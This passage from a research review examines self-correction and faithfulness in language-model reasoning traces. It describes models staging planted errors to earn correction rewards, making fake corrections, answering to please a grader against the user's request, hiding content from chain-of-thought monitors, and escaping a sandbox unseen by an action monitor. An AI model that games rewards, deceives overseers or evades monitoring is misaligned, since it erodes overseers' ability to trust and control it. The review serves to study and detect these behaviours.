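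Putting truthfulness first discourages a model from pretending that a correct step is wrong. The judge should heavily penalize the variant of the pen-price example where the model writes "Wait, 6 × 4 is 28, not 24". The judge wouldn't catch a planted error, though. If the model writes 28 on purpose, then "Wait, 6 × 4 is 24, not 28" is true, offers a correction, and identifies the exact error. A staged correction can satisfy these principles as well as an honest one because they apply to the reflection, not to how the error arose.

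Training with this reward improved accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average over four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning on the model's own critiques, and to 65.1% after reinforcement learning. The researchers' measure of effective reflection rose from 0.38 to 0.43 and then to 0.54. It is the share of reflective words that appear in responses with right answers, so it tends to rise with accuracy even if the reflections don't change. It would also count the "wait" after a planted error as effective whenever the answer was right.

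All these schemes are safer if a trace with a repaired error never earns more reward than a clean trace with the same answer. The method described earlier that gives credit only for new progress follows this rule. A developer could still reward good reflections by comparing them with other reflections on the same error, so that the model gains from repairing an error well but not from having made it.

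### Teaching correction by example

A model can also learn self-correction from examples, without being rewarded for it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial school-level mathematics problems. They used a program to insert false steps into the solutions, each immediately followed by a correction. Models trained on this material were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

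Models trained on errors didn't write more of them, even when roughly half the solution steps in the training data had an error inserted before them. The models still tended to write correct steps and corrected themselves only on the rare occasions when they made a mistake. This is possibly because the inserted errors varied while the correct step was always the same, so each particular error was less likely than the correct step. This training also didn't favour solutions with errors over clean ones, whereas a bonus for corrections would.

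Artificial errors in training data can also teach models to correct themselves. Inserting a step from later in a correct solution too early, then "correcting" it to the step that belonged there, gave nearly the same benefit as using real errors.

However, these models didn't learn the skill easily after training on error-free solutions. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model, didn't significantly improve accuracy. Full fine-tuning worked with enough examples.

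*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from light fine-tuning. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Its main measure, the "blind spot", is the proportion by which a model's success rate falls when the error is in its own response instead of the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in its own response has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

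The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models. Light fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced it by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced it by 89.3%.

The two studies may disagree because their models had different prior training. Tsui's models had already trained on a wide range of text and could often correct an error in someone else's message, so they needed only to apply that skill to their own work. The models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had trained only on error-free solutions. The measures also differ, since Tsui tested recovery from an error already present and Ye and colleagues tested accuracy on whole problems.

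Tsui found that typical training examples for non-reasoning models contain few corrections. In four of the large collections, the median example had no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections of reasoning traces, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This fits the earlier evidence that models can learn to correct themselves by imitation.

Writing "Wait" after a real error can lead a model to make a repair it would otherwise have missed, so the word is not always decoration. A reward for writing it might therefore produce real corrections early in training, and empty ones later if the model starts adding the word where there is nothing to fix. But the benchmark probably overstates how many natural errors a model can correct. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%.

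### Empty corrections and pleasing the grader

Models sometimes produce empty corrections even when nobody is trying to reward them. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), studied traces in which Qwen3-8B finds one solution and then tries others. They inserted prompts telling the model that its earlier reasoning contained an error, and sorted its responses into three groups. In a true correction, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a refusal, it denies the error or leaves it in place. In a fake correction, it changes the wording but keeps reasoning from the same mistake.

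| Response to the prompt | During the first solution | During later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 31.1% |

The 4.7% is the remainder after subtracting the other two groups. In one of the earlier pen-price variants, the correction is fake because the model retracts the 28 but still takes 10% of it. A grader who counted retractions would give the model full credit.

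These figures come from one model and from prompts that announced an error, so they don't show how often spontaneous corrections are empty. The errors were all in the first fifth of the trace, so they were also much further back in the text during the later solutions, and that distance may explain part of the fall in true corrections. The experiment also doesn't show that the model was trying to look careful. It may have accepted the prompt's claim and tried to correct the error without finding it, which would look the same.

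Other research shows that reinforcement learning can make models more responsive to what they believe a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a version of an OpenAI model from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader, disregards the user's request and answers 4.

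To measure this tendency, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents about its grader. One set described a grader that prefers one programming style and an authority, such as the user or the developer, that prefers another. The other set reversed the preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a given style. If the copy trained to believe the grader prefers that style uses it 90% of the time, and the other copy uses it 20% of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points.

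The gap tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It was also much larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. On one coding style, the gap was 86 points for that version and 33 for the original.

The experiments covered programming style and honesty, not self-correction, but they suggest that a model might stage corrections without an explicit bonus if it had learned that graders like to see them. To test this with the same method, a developer could train one copy of a model on documents describing graders who prefer visible corrections and users who prefer clean working, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If the first copy made more errors on the same problems and retracted many more, its corrections would depend on what it had learned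 about graders.

### Checks on the text

Comparing a withdrawn claim, its replacement and the later steps, as described earlier, also reveals many staged corrections. The table lists this comparison as three checks, applied to versions of the pen-price example.

| What the model writes | Withdrawn step false? | Replacement true? | Replacement used later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 × 4 is 24, not 28", then ten per cent of 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
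| "6 × 4 is 24, not 28", then ten per cent of 28 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "6 × 4 is 26, not 28", then ten per cent of 26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "6 × 4 is 28, not 24", then ten per cent of 28 | No | No | Yes |
| "Wait, let me check. 6 × 4 is 24", after a correct step 2 | Nothing withdrawn | None offered | None offered |

Only the first version deserves credit as a correction. The last is a harmless check, and a developer who rewards it will get more such checks, whether or not they are useful. As with other verdicts, the grader should record the withdrawn claim and its replacement before looking at the final answer.

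A planted error passes all three checks, because the trace looks the same as one with an honest slip.

Many traces together can provide better evidence of staging than a single trace. A developer can train two copies of a model on the same problems for the same number of training steps, one with a reward for corrections and one without, and count both errors and retractions. Easy reasoning steps are the most informative because ordinary errors on them should be rare. Suppose the copy trained without the reward gets sums like 6 × 4 wrong 1% of the time, while the copy trained with it gets them wrong 8% of the time but retracts nearly all of those errors. The reward has then taught the model to make errors it can easily fix, even if both copies give the same number of right answers.

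## What a retracted error reveals about faithfulness

The pen-price trace alone can't show whether the retraction in step 4 led the model to $21.60. To answer questions like this, researchers experiment on traces, usually by inserting an error and seeing what the model writes next.

### Inserting an error

The experimenter starts with a trace that reaches the right answer. In a clean version of the pen-price example, step 2 gives 6 × 4 as 24. The experimenter changes this to 28, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. The model might follow the error and answer $25.20, or retract it and answer $21.60. It might also recover silently, by taking ten per cent of 24 as if the 28 weren't there.

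If the model follows the error, changing the text changed the answer, so the answer depends on the text. If it recovers without mentioning the error, it didn't get 24 from the altered step. The model can still read the question, so it may have redone the sum without writing it down. Researchers disagree about what it shows when the model openly retracts the error.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran experiments like this, cutting reasoning short or adding errors to it, and found that models could still reach the right answer. Researchers generally took such recoveries as a sign that the text was unfaithful. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Yee, Li and colleagues objected that this doesn't follow when the model announces the error and explains the repair. They called a trace faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for its conclusion, so they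 counted open recoveries as faithful and silent ones as unfaithful.

They then used a method from psychology to test whether open and silent recovery respond in the same way when conditions change. They inserted wrong numbers into solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for arithmetic word problems, and labelled the continuations by hand. The table shows how each change affected the rate of each kind of recovery.

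| Change | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number wrong by 101 instead of 1 | Open up, silent down | Open slightly down, silent well up | Open slightly up, silent well up |
| Ten random characters replaced before the error | Open up, silent down | Open slightly down, silent up | Open slightly down, silent up |
| Prompt to notice and fix mistakes | Open up, silent mostly down | Open up, silent mostly down | Open up, silent mostly down |

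The difference between the two responses was statistically significant in seven of the nine comparisons. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce open and silent recoveries. A model might instead have one process for noticing errors and a separate tendency to mention them or not. That would fit GPT-4, which mentioned large errors more often than small ones. It fits Claude 3 Opus less well, which recovered from more of the large errors but announced slightly fewer of its recoveries.

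A further experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence the text gave for the correct number. GPT-4 recovered openly most often when the error was in a number copied from earlier in the text, where it could look up the original. It did so less often when the error was in a new calculation, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice. Silent recovery varied less, which suggests that open recovery depends more on what is written, as we would expect if the model is comparing one passage with another. In the pen-price example, the false total of 28 appears in both step 2 and step 3 before the model retracts it, so it is the kind of error from which GPT-4 recovered openly least often.

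### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They call a trace load-bearing if its text tightly constrains what comes next, and decorative if the model reaches the same answer whatever the text contains. They mainly tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept the 7,691 questions that it answered correctly in at least three steps.

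For each one they altered a single step, either a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two sets they made verbal changes, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. This produced 21,238 continuations, which they sorted into three groups with the help of a judge.

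| Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered questions | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Silent recovery | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Open correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |

On easy arithmetic, the model nearly always reached the right answer without mentioning the false step. On the hardest set, it gave a wrong answer about 40% of the time.

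The split between silent recovery and open correction depends heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. Jia and Mu used four versions of the prompt to have the judge re-label the 15,336 continuations that recovered, and the share labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Continuations that use the correct value and never mention the wrong one are hard to classify. Under the original prompt, the judge should count some of these as corrections because the model "corrected through computation". If the pen-price example had no step 4 and step 5 took ten per cent of 24, the judge could therefore label it a self-correction under one prompt and a silent recovery under another.

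The propagation figures had to be the same under all four prompts, because Jia and Mu re-judged only the continuations that had recovered. Better support for them comes from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed on whether the error had propagated, and their agreed labels matched the study's in 96.2% of cases. But they could make some of these judgments just by checking the final answer, since their instructions were to count any wrong final answer as propagation.

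Agreement on the three-way label was only 76.0%. The annotators read 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections as silent recoveries, so the rates of open correction on MMLU and BBH are probably too high.

The 40.9% for BBH may be too high as well. In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 24% of the BBH continuations, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to automatic scoring that misread answers given as words or option letters. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the three sets ranked in the same order.

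The sets also differed in the kind of error inserted, which could explain part of the gap. To check, Jia and Mu put verbal errors into GSM8K solutions, where 6.5% propagated, and numerical errors into a BBH task on multi-step arithmetic, where 64.5% did. Numerical errors propagated about 16 times as often on hard arithmetic as on easy arithmetic. But verbal errors on the same hard task propagated only 18.6% of the time, so the kind of error also matters when it is central to the calculation. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error were the same throughout, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

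The size of a numerical error made little difference. On the hard arithmetic, errors propagated in 68.1% of cases when a number was increased by 1 and in 66.4% when it was doubled. Yee and colleagues found that models recovered more often from larger errors, but their larger errors were off by 101, which is much easier to notice in a word problem.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern to Gemma, with propagation rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% on the three sets. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 propagated far fewer errors, at 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior acquired in training. However, they inserted these errors into the numbered solution that the model writes after its reasoning trace. If the trace was still in the model's context, the model could have copied the right value from it, so the low rates don't show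 how the model treats errors inside the trace.

Difficulty depends on the model. One model may do a sum without writing out any steps, while another may need several written steps and have to get them right. In the pen-price example, most current models can multiply 6 by 4 without writing anything down, so they probably don't need the text of step 4 to reach $21.60. A retraction in the middle of a difficult proof is more likely to affect the result.

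### What counts as faithful

Jia and Mu interpret recovery differently from Yee and colleagues. If the model reaches the right answer despite the false step, Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning did not causally determine the output, even if the model announced a correction.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, use a third definition, which asks whether the trace's conclusion agrees with how the model treated the inserted step. Let *a* be the original conclusion and *φ*(*a*) the conclusion that the inserted step implies. A continuation scores 1 in two cases:

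- the model explicitly corrects the inserted step and still concludes *a*;
- the model follows the inserted step and concludes *φ*(*a*).

Otherwise it scores 0. In the pen-price example, *a* is $21.60 and *φ*(*a*) is $25.20. The table applies all three definitions to continuations from "6 × 4 = 28".

| What the model does next | Yee and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|---|
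| Retracts the 28, answers $21.60 | Faithful | Faithful | Text did not determine the answer |
| Silently uses 24, answers $21.60 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Text did not determine the answer |
| Uses 28, answers $25.20 | Not a recovery | Faithful | Text constrained the answer |
| Retracts the 28, answers $25.20 anyway | Not a recovery | Unfaithful | Text constrained the answer |

(Xiong and colleagues have no separate category for silent recovery. A continuation that doesn't flag the error counts as following it, so it scores 0 if the answer stays the same.)

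The first row is the retracted error, and each definition supports a different conclusion about it. Under the first definition, a reader can check the argument for $21.60 and find it sound. That is useful to anyone who wants an explanation, but a model could write a sound argument for an answer it had already reached.

Passing under the second definition is evidence of consistency. What the model wrote about the error agrees with its conclusion, so a reader could have predicted the conclusion from the trace. It is harder to show that the text caused the conclusion, because a correction passes when the conclusion stays the same, which would also happen if the conclusion never depended on the text. Suppose a model always answers $21.60, and half the time adds that the 28 is wrong. It would score 1 with the remark and 0 without it, even though the remark doesn't affect the answer. This scoring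 could explain some of Xiong and colleagues' finding that explicit corrections were more faithful than other responses.

By Jia and Mu's definition, the recovery shows that the false step wasn't decisive. This is the right thing to test if the worry is that a wrong step will enter the trace from outside, such as from a web page or another AI system. But their wording is too strong for open retractions. A retraction is text too, and the model may have reached $21.60 because it had just written "6 × 4 is 24". The experiment alters the error and leaves the model free to write the correction, so it can't show whether the correction mattered. Jia and Mu add that their test doesn't measure whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

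These differences can reverse a result. Xiong and colleagues found higher faithfulness on MMLU than on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, whereas Jia and Mu found that the text mattered more on harder questions. The studies used different models and different inserted steps, but both results could be true of the same model. Suppose that in 100 continuations on an easy task, a model retracts the error in 60, follows it in 20 and recovers silently in 20. On a hard task, the counts are 20, 45 and 35. If every retraction leads to the original answer, Xiong and colleagues' score falls from 80% to 65% as the task gets harder, while the rate of error propagation rises from 20% to 45%.

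Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, define faithfulness differently. They delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time and count how often the answer changes. By this measure, OpenAI's o4-mini depended on 74–88% of its steps in five of six tasks, while GPT-5.4 depended on 0.1% when judging whether reviews were positive or negative. A working retraction would do badly on this test. Deleting step 2 of the pen-price example should leave the answer at $21.60, because step 4 retracts step 2. Deleting step 4 probably wouldn't change the answer either, since steps 5 and 6 contain the corrected figures.

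Basu and Chakraborty also show that a trace can matter as a whole even if no single step does. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on the arithmetic problems was 94 percentage points higher when it wrote out its reasoning, yet deleting any one step changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate faithfulness from efficiency. They compare the earlier steps that logically support each step with the ones that the model's predictions actually depend on. If the two agree, the trace is faithful. It is efficient if the dependence is concentrated on steps that lead to the answer. A trace can therefore be "faithful yet inefficient" when the model really does follow a detour. That is a fair description of an honest version of the pen-price trace, where the model believes the 28 for two steps and then changes course. (None of these definitions is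 the one in GRACE, which asks whether the source passages support a step.)

### Silent corrections that nobody planted

If models often recover silently from inserted errors, they might do the same with their own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked in unedited traces for this pattern, which it calls a restoration error.

The search found no evidence of restoration errors beyond cases that probably came from contaminated data. Most of the models had training data up to mid-2024, and all the question sets included older questions. A model that remembers the answer to a published problem can give that answer no matter how bad its written steps are.

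This contrasts sharply with the inserted-error experiments, where silent recovery was the most common outcome on school mathematics. One explanation is selection. An experimenter can insert a false sum into a problem the model can easily solve, but the model seldom makes such a mistake on its own. Its own errors are more likely to occur on problems where it lacks the knowledge to correct them. Contamination can't fully explain silent recovery from planted errors, since the study of the critique mechanism described in the first section also found it on new, unpublished problems.

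The negative result also depends on how well the search could detect a figure that changed without comment. The models that Lee and colleagues studied often abandoned a false step by just switching to a different strategy. A reader of the trace then learns as little about whether the model noticed the mistake as they would from a restoration error, though the two aren't quite the same.

### Testing the correction itself

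A more direct approach is to leave the model's mistakes alone and alter its corrections. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored how much any step in a trace affects the answer. They cut the trace off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability the model gives the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they change the numbers in the step slightly and measure again. If the probability barely changes, the step has little effect.

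They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all of those steps altered too. The first comparison tests whether the answer needs the step, and the second tests whether the step can lead to the answer without much help from the others. The score is the average size of the two differences:

score = ½ × (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|)

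Suppose we are testing the retraction in the pen-price example. With steps 1 to 3 intact, the probability of $21.60 is 0.90 after the retraction and 0.60 after a version that reads "6 × 4 is 25, not 28". With the earlier steps altered, the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10. The score is ½ × (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.35, so the retraction matters a good deal. If both differences were close to zero, the model would be writing the retraction without using it. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

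By this standard, decorative steps are common. On problems from the MATH dataset, they made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Steps where a model checks its own work can be decorative too. In one example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression and then checked the result with a second method, but altering the check had almost no effect on the answer. In another, the researchers altered the numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

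This shows that a passage can look like self-correction without affecting the answer, but it doesn't show how often that is true of retractions. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and the published examples of decorative checks confirm a result that was already right. Such a check has little to change, whereas a retraction has to correct a false claim. A low score can also mean that the step repeats information found elsewhere in the question or the trace.

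Some evidence suggests that backtracking has more influence than ordinary steps. Xiong and colleagues inserted the same kinds of misleading content either as a normal next step or as a reconsideration of earlier work. When the inserted step relabelled the answer options on GPQA questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 40.4% for faithfulness if the step was normal and 68.8% if it was a reconsideration. They suggest that backtracking prompts the model to re-evaluate its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Bogdan and colleagues that reran traces 100 times and identified planning and backtracking sentences as important.

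If models do attend especially to reconsiderations, a false one could be more harmful than an ordinary mistake. A model whose trace contains "Wait, 6 × 4 is 28, not 24" may be more likely to use 28 in later steps than if the 28 had appeared without the "Wait".

A retraction can also change the reasoning that follows it in the trace without affecting the answer. Reasoning models usually write a separate answer after the trace, and Xiong and colleagues tested whether that answer follows from the trace by changing the trace's conclusion. On GPQA, QwQ-32B's answer matched the altered conclusion only 19.5% of the time, on average. Ignoring a conclusion that doesn't fit the earlier reasoning may be sensible, but it means the last line of a trace doesn't always determine the answer.

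Researchers have also tried to control whether a model uses a step by altering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Zhao and colleagues took cases in which a model had written a correct check, ignored it and answered wrongly. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with influential steps corrected up to about 51% of these answers, which suggests that the unused checks contained usable information. Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method. At the strongest setting, it changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed an error, and it had almost no effect on silent recoveries.

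For a single retraction, a grader with access to the model can run a simpler version of these tests. In the pen-price example, the grader would cut the trace after step 3 and ask for an immediate answer, many times. If the model usually answers $21.60 already, step 4 can't have led it there. If it usually answers $25.20, the grader can change step 4 to "6 × 4 is 26, not 28" and ask again. An answer of $23.40 would show that the model uses the figure written in the retraction, while $21.60 would suggest that it had worked out the total itself and that the text only reports the result.

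### Inserted errors are not the model's own

Most of these findings come from errors that a researcher wrote. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously produce some of the errors they inserted, such as a sudden announcement that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus. They defend the method as a way to simulate false information that reaches a model from tools, documents or other AI systems, and it suits that purpose well.

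Inserting errors is a less reliable way to study natural retractions, and it probably makes models look better at recovering than they are. Jia and Mu and Yee and colleagues used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so it could usually find the right value. A model's own mistake may come from a gap in its knowledge that remains when it checks its work. Tsui's results, described in the previous section, support this, since models caught very few of the natural mistakes they had earlier left uncorrected. An error in the model's own style may also be harder for it to notice than one that someone else inserted.

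When a trace openly corrects an inserted error, the correction also needs checking before it counts as a repair. The fake corrections in "Forest of Errors" changed the wording but kept the mistake.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The models in the inserted-error experiments are small or old by current standards, and newer ones can do more reasoning without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

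One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture.

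Jia and Mu found that text constrains the answer less when a task is easy for the model. If that holds for frontier models, the written steps will stop mattering on a growing range of problems as models improve. A retraction in a 40-minute problem may once have been good evidence that the model was using its written steps to reach the answer, but it would be weaker evidence for a model that can solve the problem without them.

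The second change is in how well models can keep content out of their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this ability as low across frontier reasoning models. AISI has now found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, as 凤凰网 reports, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's later study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability.

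AISI tested only models that had received explicit instructions, and gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. But a model that can leave out a topic on request could presumably leave out its mistakes too. Told to show only clean working, it might write the pen-price trace without steps 2 to 4 even if it had first arrived at 28. A grader would then see no error or retraction because the model had followed its instructions, and couldn't use their absence to judge how often it goes wrong.

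Monitoring a model's actions doesn't fully make up for gaps in its written reasoning. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict a program's actions, researchers told models to try to escape while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Written reasoning, including its retractions, is therefore still worth reading even where it isn't a full record of how the model reached its answer.
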